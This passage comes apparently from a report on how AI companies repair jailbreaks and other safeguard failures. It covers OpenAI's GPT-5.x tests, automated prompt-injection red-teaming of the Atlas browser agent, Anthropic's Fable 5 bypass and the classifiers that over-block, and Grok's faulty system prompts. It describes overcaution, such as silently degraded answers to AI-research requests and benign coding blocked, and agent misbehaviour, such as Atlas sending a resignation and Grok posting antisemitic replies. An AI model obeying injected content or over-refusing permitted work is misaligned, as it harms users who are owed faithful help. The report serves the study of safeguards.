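This resembles how a software vendor handles a report, and the order is sensible because a filter can reduce the danger while the team decides whether to retrain. But OpenAI sets no deadline for any step. The protocol also has no public severity scale and no promise to tell the reporter or the public about a repair. Outsiders therefore have no standard for judging whether a given response was fast.

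The card also reports repairs made before release. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found seven universal jailbreaks over four rounds of testing, which began on an older model with earlier safeguards. All seven also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched them and planned to send the updated system to the institute, which had not yet tested it on the day of release.

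OpenAI gave a fuller account two months later. The institute had begun testing the biological safeguards in May 2025 and met OpenAI's staff about once a week until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. It filed more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some with ordinary engineering, to others with changes in how it enforced its policy, and to others with extra training for its classifiers. Some faults were in the product's configuration and let harmful material through unchecked, so a jailbreak report can lead to a conventional software repair.

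According to OpenAI, the institute considered the full set of safeguards substantially stronger by the end. By then, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated methods and set off many warnings, which in normal use would probably lead OpenAI to ban the account. The institute had advantages that an attacker lacks, including access to the private reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring model and an exemption from bans, so its success overstates how easily an outsider could find jailbreaks.

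Some reports end without a repair. In another exercise, 16 specialists with doctorates relevant to biological safety sent OpenAI 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded its internal risk thresholds. For each of those 16 submissions, OpenAI either patched the problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the answer. OpenAI does not say how many it patched. Software vendors likewise close some reports by ruling that a program works as intended, and a fair record of repair times would have to count reports closed without a repair separately.

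Changes to a model during testing can also make an evaluation's results unreliable. While SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, was testing ChatGPT agent, the agent apparently stopped working through long series of searches and calculations and began answering after a single step of about 15 seconds. On the affected questions, it scored below o3, an older OpenAI model. The cause may have been a deliberate update or a malfunction, but either way, the scores on those questions do not measure the agent SecureBio had set out to test.

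### Finding and repairing attacks on Atlas

OpenAI's web browser, Atlas, includes an agent that can click and type for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) describes a cycle that can begin without an outside report.

OpenAI first trains a language model to attack the browser agent. The attacking model tries an attack in a simulator that shows how the agent would reason and act, then uses the result to improve the attack and tries again. Training rewards it for successful attacks. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, and the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

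OpenAI then trains a new version of the browser agent on the successful attacks, focusing on those that the current agent fails to resist. It also uses records of the attacks to improve its monitoring and standing instructions. Finally, OpenAI replaces the old version for all users, as it had recently done after its attacking model found a new class of prompt injection.

The main advantage is that OpenAI can start a repair before anyone outside the company finds the attack. OpenAI can also see the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders cannot. But the attacking model can miss methods that a person would think of, and OpenAI says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

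Repair speed is usually measured from report to fix, but no outsider reported this flaw. The measurement would have to start when the attacking model first succeeded, and OpenAI published neither that date nor the date users' browsers were updated. OpenAI did announce that it had replaced the model, which is more open than a silent update, but it did not say how often the new version resists the attacks that defeated the old one.

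### The unverified repair to GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with extra safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute had tested the model before release and rated it among the strongest it had seen on cybersecurity tasks. One test simulated a break-in to a company network, with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 completed it in one of ten attempts, while Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, which summarises the institute's published results, reports two of ten. The result shows why bypassing the safeguards would matter, although the simulation had no active defenders.

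After six hours of expert work, the institute found a universal jailbreak that produced prohibited answers to every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied for the test. The jailbreak also worked in long tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then made several updates to its safeguards, but the institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. Digital Watch reports the same account from the institute's side.

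The fix may work even though it is unverified. OpenAI also hired outside testers, and the final version blocked every serious cybersecurity jailbreak they had found and confirmed. This is evidence that the safeguards had improved. However, the system card gives no result for the institute's jailbreak on the final version, a test OpenAI could have run itself.

With conventional software, the institute could have checked the fix by repeating the attack on the public release. It could presumably have tried its jailbreak on the public GPT-5.5 too, but an ordinary account would not show which safeguard had blocked a request, and OpenAI might suspend the account partway through the test. Developers also access the model differently from ChatGPT users, and OpenAI (2026) updated the card on 24 April to describe the safeguards on developer access. Confirming that a fix works in one product would not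 necessarily confirm that it works in the other.

OpenAI gives no dates for the institute's report or the updates, so we can't tell from its account how long it took to fix GPT-5.5. The six hours is how long the institute took to develop the attack, not how long the repair took.

### What changed with GPT-5.6

The next tests, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, were more thorough. Over several rounds, the institute reported jailbreaks and OpenAI improved the system. The institute could read the exact policy and the monitoring model's reasoning, and could immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. In every round up to the release, it found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours, that appeared to leave the model's abilities intact.

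OpenAI reports no configuration problem this time. By the release, it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks reported. That wording does not show that the institute had confirmed the last fixes, although repeated rounds gave the institute a chance to test earlier ones. The institute expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

OpenAI also measured one repair directly. It spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching for universal jailbreaks and ran the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. An attacker could still solve 10.0% with the first version of the safeguards on, but 0% after further changes.

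These are the most informative numbers OpenAI has given for any repair discussed here, because they compare the same attack before and after the repair. This kind of result is also the easiest to achieve, since OpenAI had used this attack to decide what to strengthen. The institute's record suggests that there will be another jailbreak, and the 0% is little evidence that the repair would stop it.

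OpenAI is less worried about jailbreaks that work for only one request. It argues that a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that the attacker's effort would grow exponentially if each exchange needed a new jailbreak. This holds if one failure forces the attacker to start again. An attacker with a 50% chance of success at each of 20 exchanges would complete the whole sequence about once in a million tries. If the attacker can instead retry only the exchange that failed, the same task takes about 40 requests on average. The argument therefore depends on OpenAI noticing repeated failures and acting against the account.

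OpenAI estimates that the stronger safeguards on Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones, and it accepts that they also interfere with harmless work. ChatGPT users can choose to retry a blocked request on a less capable model, so they at least know that another model is answering.

### Why these cases give no typical time to fix

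In the dated cases, OpenAI's fixes took between one business day and about three months. The middle of that range is not a reliable estimate of OpenAI's usual speed, because it comes only from published cases, all of which ended in a fix.

People who find flaws commonly wait for a fix before they publish, so a flaw that the provider never fixes may never appear in the record. Suppose researchers report eleven flaws, and the provider fixes five within a week and leaves six open after 90 days. The median time to fix all eleven is more than 90 days, because more than half are still open, but a list of completed fixes would show a median of under a week. Project Zero's list avoids this error by including overdue reports.

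OpenAI and those who report flaws to it also have reasons to publish some cases and not others. OpenAI presented the CAISI repair as an example of successful cooperation with governments, and a slow repair would have made a poor example. Zenity and Radware sell security products and gain from publicizing dramatic flaws, which a provider is likely to fix first. Bounty rules may restrict what other finders can say. These pressures mostly make fast repairs more likely to be published. But slow repairs do sometimes become public, as in the two Radware cases, and a researcher who has waited for months may publish out of frustration.

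Jailbreaks are even harder to count. The institute's best-documented findings are not individually dated, and they came before a release, when few people could have misused them. For jailbreaks found after release, outsiders would need the date of every report OpenAI accepted, including those still open, and the date OpenAI deployed each fix. OpenAI probably has most of these dates already, because its remediation team routinely reviews all such findings.

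## Claude Fable 5: a reported bypass, a suspension and a new classifier

OpenAI generally kept its models in service while it repaired them. Anthropic, however, withdrew Claude Fable 5 under a US government order three days after releasing it, and brought it back 19 days later with a new safety classifier. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the reported bypass was. Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks.

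### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners doing defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says that the company, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak. The Miami Herald cites a person close to the company as saying that the government approved the release.

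Researchers at Amazon then found a way past the safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised concerns about the models that week, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026). *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) traces the government's action to a phone call from Jassy.

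At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order unprecedented, partly because the department had not previously treated remote access to cloud software as an export. An Anthropic customer has sued to overturn the order.

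On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress" in talks with Anthropic, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline even though it had stronger safeguards, which suggests the government based its decision on who would be using Mythos. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to its own products the next day and told customers using it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud that access would take a little longer.

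The time to fix was roughly 19 to 22 days. The Amazon researchers found the bypass after the release on 9 June, Anthropic had reviewed a report of it by 12 June, and the new classifier entered service on 1 July. Some of that time went on negotiation, and Anthropic may have finished the classifier earlier. The public could have used the bypass for about three days at most, because the suspension stopped all use of the model.

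### What the bypass gave an attacker

The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. When Anthropic tested other models on the same material, several less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work and none of the abilities unique to Mythos.

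According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the Trump administration said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Mayer Brown, summarising press reports, likewise says that the method gave access to unrestricted abilities such as finding previously unknown software flaws. But Anthropic said on 12 June that the flaws in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known.

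Anthropic's tests are good evidence about the flaws listed in the report. If a cheap public model can find the same flaws, an attacker gains nothing by getting them from Fable 5. The tests are weaker evidence of what the technique could have produced on harder targets. To settle that, testers would have to apply the technique to problems that only Mythos can solve and publish how often it worked.

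The government has not published such a result. After the order, Just Security noted that officials had released neither its text nor their reasons for it. In his letter lifting the controls, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. The quoted passage contains no assessment of the bypass.

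CAISI, an independent body, tested the safeguards before and after the repair and, according to Anthropic's announcement, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Officials had reportedly told CAISI earlier that month to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. The public cannot see the results of CAISI's tests.

Whether the suspension was justified depends on which account is right. If the bypass gave access to Mythos's full abilities, taking the model offline was reasonable while no fix existed. If it gave only what Haiku 4.5 gives, the suspension did not hinder attackers, and it deprived programmers and security staff of a tool for almost three weeks. The published evidence better supports Anthropic's account, because Anthropic named the models it tested and anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison.

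### The safety margin

Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories, which Anthropic described shortly after Fable 5 returned:

- **Prohibited uses**, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. Fable 5's classifiers should block all of them.
- **High-risk dual uses**, such as testing a company's defences by breaking in, are normal work for security professionals but identical to an attack without the owner's permission. Anthropic blocks these until it has better ways to confirm who is asking.
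- **Low-risk dual uses** include finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic allows many of these requests and blocks a large fraction.
- **Benign uses** include debugging and installing patches. Anthropic does not intend to block these, so any block is a mistake.

The safety margin consists of the low-risk and benign requests that Anthropic blocks because a classifier cannot reliably tell a security tester from an attacker. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

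A stricter boundary produces many false positives because harmful requests are rare. In a made-up example, a million coding requests include 100 harmful ones. A classifier might catch 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flag 0.1% of the others. With a stricter boundary, it might catch 99% and wrongly flag 1%. The stricter boundary stops 9 more harmful requests and blocks about 9,000 more harmless ones. Any classifier with overlapping scores for harmful and harmless requests has this problem.

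Anthropic had placed the behaviour in Amazon's report inside the safety margin, so the June classifier mostly stops something the company considers low-risk. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also produces more false positives in routine coding and debugging, which Anthropic lists as benign. The company did not say how many more. Users had already complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

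Better classifiers can reduce the number of harmless requests that are refused. In one newer design that Anthropic describes, a small classifier reads every conversation and passes doubtful ones to a stronger classifier, where the older system might have refused them. This design also costs less to run, since the small classifier handles most conversations alone. It still has to separate the requests it allows from those it blocks, but it wrongly blocks fewer harmless ones.

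### Visible fallbacks and silent changes

At launch, Fable 5 showed users a fallback notice for only some kinds of requests. When users asked for help training advanced language models, it gave them worse answers without a notice.

Researchers objected strongly, and some said the practice would obstruct people who test the model or study AI in the public interest. The researcher Nathan Lambert argued that a model that quietly becomes less capable is "categorically misaligned", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Late on 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic announced that it would instead send these requests to Opus 4.8 and tell the user. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, praised the quick change but said it did not fully repair the broken trust.

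A visible fallback helps attackers by showing them that an attempt failed, so they can try another wording. Without a notice, they may waste days on a subtly worse answer. But a silent fallback can also mislead people who aren't attackers, and false positives increase their number. A programmer may build on a poor answer, and a researcher may publish a lower test score than the full model would have achieved. Anthropic's classifiers for cybersecurity and biology already gave notices, so the company had evidently accepted the security risk in fields where misuse could do great harm. That weakened any security argument for withholding notices on AI research requests.

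The reversal took about a day, far less time than the repair of the Amazon bypass. Anthropic already had a fallback model running and a way to notify users, so it mostly had to apply them to another subject. The public could also see the problem, and customers were complaining loudly.

### Loosening the biology classifier

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Its tests suggested that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon help that they could not find elsewhere, and the company didn't yet have a classifier that could separate such requests from ordinary ones. The two are hard to separate because useful research often involves dangerous material. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril, for instance, after isolating toxic components of snake venom. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by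 weeks or months.

On 7 August, 59 days after the release, Anthropic introduced a narrower classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 could now explain laboratory results, discuss symptoms and help with schoolwork. It still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model, by then Claude Opus 5, so it remained unsuitable for professional drug development.

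Anthropic first rewrote the classifier's constitution, the rules for what to block and allow, and listed the harmless uses. It asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. Anthropic published no figure for this check, so outsiders know how much more the classifier lets through but not how many of the newly allowed requests are dangerous.

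Anthropic took about three weeks to tighten one classifier and more than eight to loosen the biology classifier. This does not prove that tightening is generally faster, because the classifiers cover different subjects and the periods start from different events. The biology period is counted from the model's release, although Anthropic says only that it rewrote the rules over "several weeks". The June tightening was also unusually urgent, because Anthropic could not offer Fable 5 to anyone until the government was satisfied.

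There are still good reasons to expect loosening to take longer. A developer can tighten a classifier against a reported bypass using examples of that bypass and a test showing that the classifier now blocks them. Loosening one safely requires showing that none of the newly allowed requests will help a dangerous user, including requests nobody has thought of yet. A mistake in loosening is also more serious, because users will complain about a classifier that is too strict and Anthropic can adjust it, whereas a biology classifier that is too loose could contribute to a catastrophe.

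A fairer comparison would follow the cybersecurity classifier itself and measure how long the extra false positives from June lasted. Anthropic promised on 30 June to reduce them but set no date. It has also changed its monitoring since launch, when it required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in September the company introduced a system for businesses that monitors automatically for misuse without retaining customers' data. This may suit customers better, but investigators who discover a new jailbreak will have fewer old conversations to search for it.

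### A draft scale for jailbreak severity

The June dispute was hard to resolve partly because developers and governments had no agreed way to rate the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic has since drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

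An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get an initial level.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the attacker gets beyond existing tools | Other available tools do the same | Expert-level output that could do severe harm |
| Breadth | How many targets or tasks it works on | One flaw only | Many kinds of attack |
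| Ease of weaponization | How much work turns it into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain it | Months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted finder | Already public |

If capability gain is zero, the assessor stops and assigns CJS-0, even if the jailbreak is public, easy to use and works on every task. Otherwise the sum of the scores sets a minimum level, which the assessor may raise but not lower. Reasons for raising it include a single output dangerous enough to justify a higher level, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and other open jailbreaks that become worse when combined with this one.

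Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that was disclosed in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken an AI model that month and used it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have scored high because the attacker would have gained a great deal. A jailbreak used to find the same flaw today is rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects it. The rule against lowering a level therefore applies within one assessment, and a new assessment years later can give a lower result.

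By contrast, the CVSS base score describes lasting properties of a software flaw, such as whether an attacker needs an account and how much control an attack gives. Log4Shell still has a base score of 10.0, although defenders have known about it for years. Users can adjust the overall score for their own systems and for evidence of attacks, but the base score does not depend on what other tools an attacker might have. That makes sense for installed software, because an unpatched server is just as vulnerable when attackers can also break in elsewhere. But a jailbreak usually gives its user information or labour, which is worth less if another model supplies it freely.

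However, a CJS level depends on a comparison that two assessors can make differently. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass provided no capability gain and would be CJS-0. By the administration's account, it gave access to abilities that no other public model had and would score near the top. The two sides could have used the scale to identify which question to test, but not to answer it. The minimum also gives limited protection against a developer that wants a low rating, because the developer can score the axes in its own favor at the start. A reader can recalculate a CVSS score from a public description of the flaw, but would need the jailbreak and access to the model to recalculate a CJS level.

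Another weakness of the discoverability axis is that a jailbreak scores zero if a trusted finder keeps it confidential, which assumes that nobody else will find it soon. Project Zero and Anthropic are both shortening their disclosure deadlines for software because AI has made that assumption unsafe. Human experts at the UK institute often needed only hours to find jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, so attackers may soon find a jailbreak even if its first finder keeps it confidential.

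### Response times the scale leaves open

Anthropic has set a response time only for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. In such a case, Anthropic will begin deploying "preliminary mitigations" immediately after confirming the severity, and a team will watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Researchers can submit suspected jailbreaks through a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws.

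The promise sets no deadline for confirming a jailbreak's severity or for replacing the preliminary measures with a full repair. For less severe jailbreaks, the June announcement and the draft scale set no times. CISA's three-day deadline for the most dangerous software flaws would be too strict to copy directly, because it applies to installing a finished patch, which is easier than making one. But Anthropic could publish target times for each severity level, perhaps with separate targets for a first response and a tested repair, and report how often it met them.

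Responding quickly to mild jailbreaks would not always be better. The June classifier shows that a hurried fix can make a model less useful, even when the weakness is minor. A longer target response time for CJS-1 jailbreaks would give the developer time to measure false positives before release. A CJS-0 jailbreak may not justify any new block.

### What the NIST proof establishes

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, it said that making a model immune to all jailbreaks is probably impossible. The same day, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publicised *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), in which one of its scientists argues mathematically for a similar conclusion. NIST said that no finite set of guardrails can resist every hostile prompt, and that "there will always be a way" to make an AI system disregard its rules.

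The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a fixed set of mathematical rules cannot prove every mathematical truth. Vassilev considers all the prompts that a policy forbids. There are infinitely many, since anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer. The proof then proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a large number *n*. For a forbidden prompt *x*, consider the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits".
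2. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Suppose a checking system could prove the statement for some prompt. Someone could then write a program that searches through all possible proofs until it finds one, and outputs the prompt concerned.
4. That program would be short. It has to store the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits, plus a fixed set of instructions. If *n* is a million, storing it takes only 20 bits.
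5. For large *n*, a program shorter than *n* bits would therefore output a prompt that supposedly no such program can output. This is a contradiction, so the checking system can never prove the statement, even where it is true.

This shows that any checking system misses some truths about forbidden prompts. However, the truth in question concerns the length of computer programs, not whether a prompt is forbidden or whether a guardrail will block it. A guardrail that refused every prompt would stop *x* without proving anything about program lengths. The proof therefore doesn't establish that some hostile prompt will always get through. Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which accept prompts of limited length, but it relies on the same kind of statement.

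In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove a limit on filters for models that can produce any text. A filter can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one only if some algorithm can correctly decide, for every text, whether the policy forbids it, because a perfect filter would itself be that algorithm.

For some policies, no such algorithm exists. One example is a rule that forbids programs based on what they do when run, since no algorithm can predict this for every program. A filter that catches everything such a policy forbids must also block infinitely many permitted texts. If it wrongly blocked only a finite number, the developer could list those as exceptions and have a perfect filter, which is impossible. In this idealised setting, a developer who wants to catch everything forbidden needs something like Anthropic's safety margin,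 and better engineering cannot remove it entirely.

The theorem does not establish how often mistakes happen in ordinary use. A filter could misclassify infinitely many texts that are all so rare that nobody ever encounters one. The theorem also does not apply in the same way to outputs of limited length, where a perfect filter exists in principle, though building it might require an impossibly long list. Amer and colleagues recommend that policies state a tolerated error rate for a given kind of use and a given attacker. Anthropic partly does this with its figure of over 99%. It names the technique but does not state how many attempts it made, how it varied them or how skilled an attacker it had in mind.

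A developer can block a particular prompt, but a variation may still work. The best evidence that such gaps persist comes from experience. For example, the UK institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of tests on GPT-5.6. Vassilev advises developers to keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails when they find one and prepare to limit the damage when one succeeds. The aim is to make a new attack require more resources than attackers have. This advice fits the evidence, even if the proof does not fully support it.

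### Training against a few examples

If bypasses keep appearing, fixing them quickly matters more than any single fix. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a defence can adapt to an attack from very few examples. Some of the team worked at Anthropic.

The researchers took six known families of jailbreak and gave the defence as few as one successful example from each. A language model then wrote about 1,000 similar prompts per family, aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers retrained an input classifier, which reads each request before the main model does, on these prompts and on harmless requests from real users. They adjusted the classifier's threshold so that it would not just refuse more often. They then tested it on new attacks from the same families and on altered versions it had not seen.

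After one example from each family, the retrained classifier cut the success rate of familiar attacks by 99.6%, averaged over three models, and of altered attacks by 93.6%. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. Adding the invented examples lowered the average success rate across both kinds of attack from 12% to about 1.3%. The researchers also had a language model write text patterns to match the attacks. This much simpler filter worked well on familiar attacks but much worse on altered ones.

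Anthropic's figure of over 99% is for the specific technique in Amazon's report, so it corresponds to the 99.6% from the easier test rather than the 93.6% from the harder one. A determined attacker would change the technique, and Anthropic has published no figure for that. The new classifier may handle variations better than the 2024 method did, since it draws on two more years of research, but the published figure does not measure this.

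Rapid response also has limits that better training cannot remove. The developer must notice a jailbreak before it can respond, and an attacker who keeps it secret may use it for a long time. Peng and colleagues add that the method suits cases where each success does little harm, because the developer then has time to react. It works better against a cyberattack that takes hundreds of requests than against a dangerous biological recipe that someone could obtain in one answer. This difference helps justify Anthropic's choice to block almost all biology at launch rather than start with a narrower filter and repair it as problems appeared.

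Later systems try to detect new attacks automatically. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) treats a request that looks unlike its training data as a possible new attack. In tests, it recognised 96% of such attacks and learned to block all of them after a median of two rounds of updating. An existing classifier, LlamaGuard, took twice as many rounds and, before updating, stopped only 12% of unfamiliar attacks in the worst case. Updating can also make a classifier worse at its original task. After the updates, *AdaptiveGuard* scored 85% on familiar data, against 80% for LlamaGuard, on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms.

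*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a self-updating guardrail that the company Sangfor uses with real customers. One AI agent writes training examples based on a new failure, and another checks them. The system can automatically flag conversations on unfamiliar subjects if they are more unusual than 99% of its training data. But its developers consider automatic detection unreliable for new jailbreak techniques, and a security team confirms each of those failures before retraining starts. Customers such as banks are often the ones who discover that the guardrail has missed a harmful subject.

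These methods can shorten the training stage, which was probably not the slowest part of the Fable 5 repair. Anthropic also had to study Amazon's report, compare other models, let CAISI test the result and satisfy the Commerce Department. A developer could prepare for much of that work by keeping a fixed set of harmless coding requests to measure false positives, and by agreeing with outside testers on how quickly they will check an urgent repair.

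## Grok: changes to the system prompt and image rules after public incidents

Anthropic took weeks to retrain a classifier for Fable 5, but a change to a system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model, takes effect much sooner. In 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice had to correct the system prompt of its chatbot Grok after earlier changes to it had made Grok misbehave in public. In January 2026, xAI tried to stop Grok from editing photographs to undress people. It added restrictions over more than two weeks, but testers still got past them in March.

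Grok has an account on the social network X, which Musk also controls, and replies there to users who mention it. Anyone can read those replies, so outsiders often notice a fault as soon as xAI does.

### Two faulty sets of instructions

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. xAI later said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, directing Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic (VentureBeat, *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*).

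xAI did not say when its staff noticed the behaviour or when they restored the prompt. Outsiders saw it stop within a few hours, and someone deleted many of the replies, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The deletions removed evidence that could have shown exactly when the fault began and ended. xAI gave its explanation late the next day, after ignoring reporters' questions for more than a day.

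The July fault lasted longer, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's fuller timeline of it. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, xAI changed some of the code behind Grok's account. Grok then posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI noticed the problem the next morning and disabled the account's replies at about 3 pm, at least three hours after noticing and 16 hours after the change went live.

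By early that evening in California, xAI had announced that it was removing posts and had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). xAI published its full explanation late on 11 July. It had removed the faulty instructions by then but did not say on which day.

According to xAI, the code change had accidentally restored old instructions. To find out which ones mattered, its staff removed or altered lines and watched how Grok's answers changed. The programmer Willison (2025) reproduces the three instructions they blamed, which told Grok to "tell it like it is" without worrying about offending people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI said that together these made Grok echo extremist posts instead of refusing.

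This explanation may be incomplete. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, objected that changing the prompt does not push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. If so, the prompt triggered the behaviour, but weak safety training made it possible, and editing the prompt would leave that weakness in the model's weights.

### Why a quick repair route also lets mistakes through

The provider's servers add the system prompt to each request before the model processes it, so an edit applies to every later reply. If the provider has kept the old text, it can reverse a bad edit even faster than it can write a new one.

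A faulty edit to the system prompt reaches users as fast as a good one. Training a new model takes time and many people, so someone may notice a mistake before release, but one employee can rewrite a sentence of the prompt in minutes. Requiring review helps only if the system blocks unreviewed changes. In May, someone bypassed xAI's review process, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025).

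An employee had also made an unapproved change in February 2025, which briefly stopped Grok from using sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reports that after the May incident, xAI promised checks to prevent unreviewed edits and a team to watch for problems around the clock. The July fault came less than eight weeks later, and members of Congress then asked xAI, in the Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), which checks it had actually introduced.

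Those checks might not have prevented the July fault even if xAI had introduced all of them. xAI traced the fault to a change elsewhere in the code that brought old instructions back into use. A reviewer who looked only at edits to the prompt could have missed it. To catch it, xAI would have had to test the complete, assembled prompt that the model receives.

Testing a prompt edit before release need not take long. The May fault affected questions about baseball, so a few dozen ordinary questions would probably have exposed it. The July fault depended partly on what other users had written, so a tester would have needed to include hostile conversations. A provider could also try an edit on a small share of replies first. In an emergency, it could skip these steps when restoring a prompt it has already tested, but a new prompt can introduce another fault.

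### The published prompts

After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site where readers can see each recorded change. Neowin called this a first for a leading AI company. Outsiders can now read the wording of a behavioural patch, which providers rarely reveal.

Publishing Grok's system prompt proved useful within weeks. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added an instruction telling Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Two days after Grok's antisemitic posts, Czopek (2025) pointed to this change in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* Willison's best guess on the same day was also that this instruction and another published one had caused the posts.

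xAI then blamed different lines of the system prompt. Willison found that the one about not being afraid to offend people did not appear anywhere in the history published on GitHub, so anyone investigating there would have been studying the wrong text. The published instruction may still have contributed, but outsiders cannot tell because xAI did not release the results of its experiments.

xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July, and users found that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving an opinion. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" jokes. The July repair had removed the old instructions, but material from the incident was still online.

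By 15 July xAI had edited the prompts and published the changes. xAI told Grok in one new line to rely on its "independent analysis" instead of the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI, and in another not to trust outside sources about its own identity. It later added three words to one of these lines, and readers could see that change too. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports the repair as xAI's claim. Readers can see what xAI wrote in the published prompts, but they could confirm that the behaviour had stopped only by questioning Grok repeatedly.

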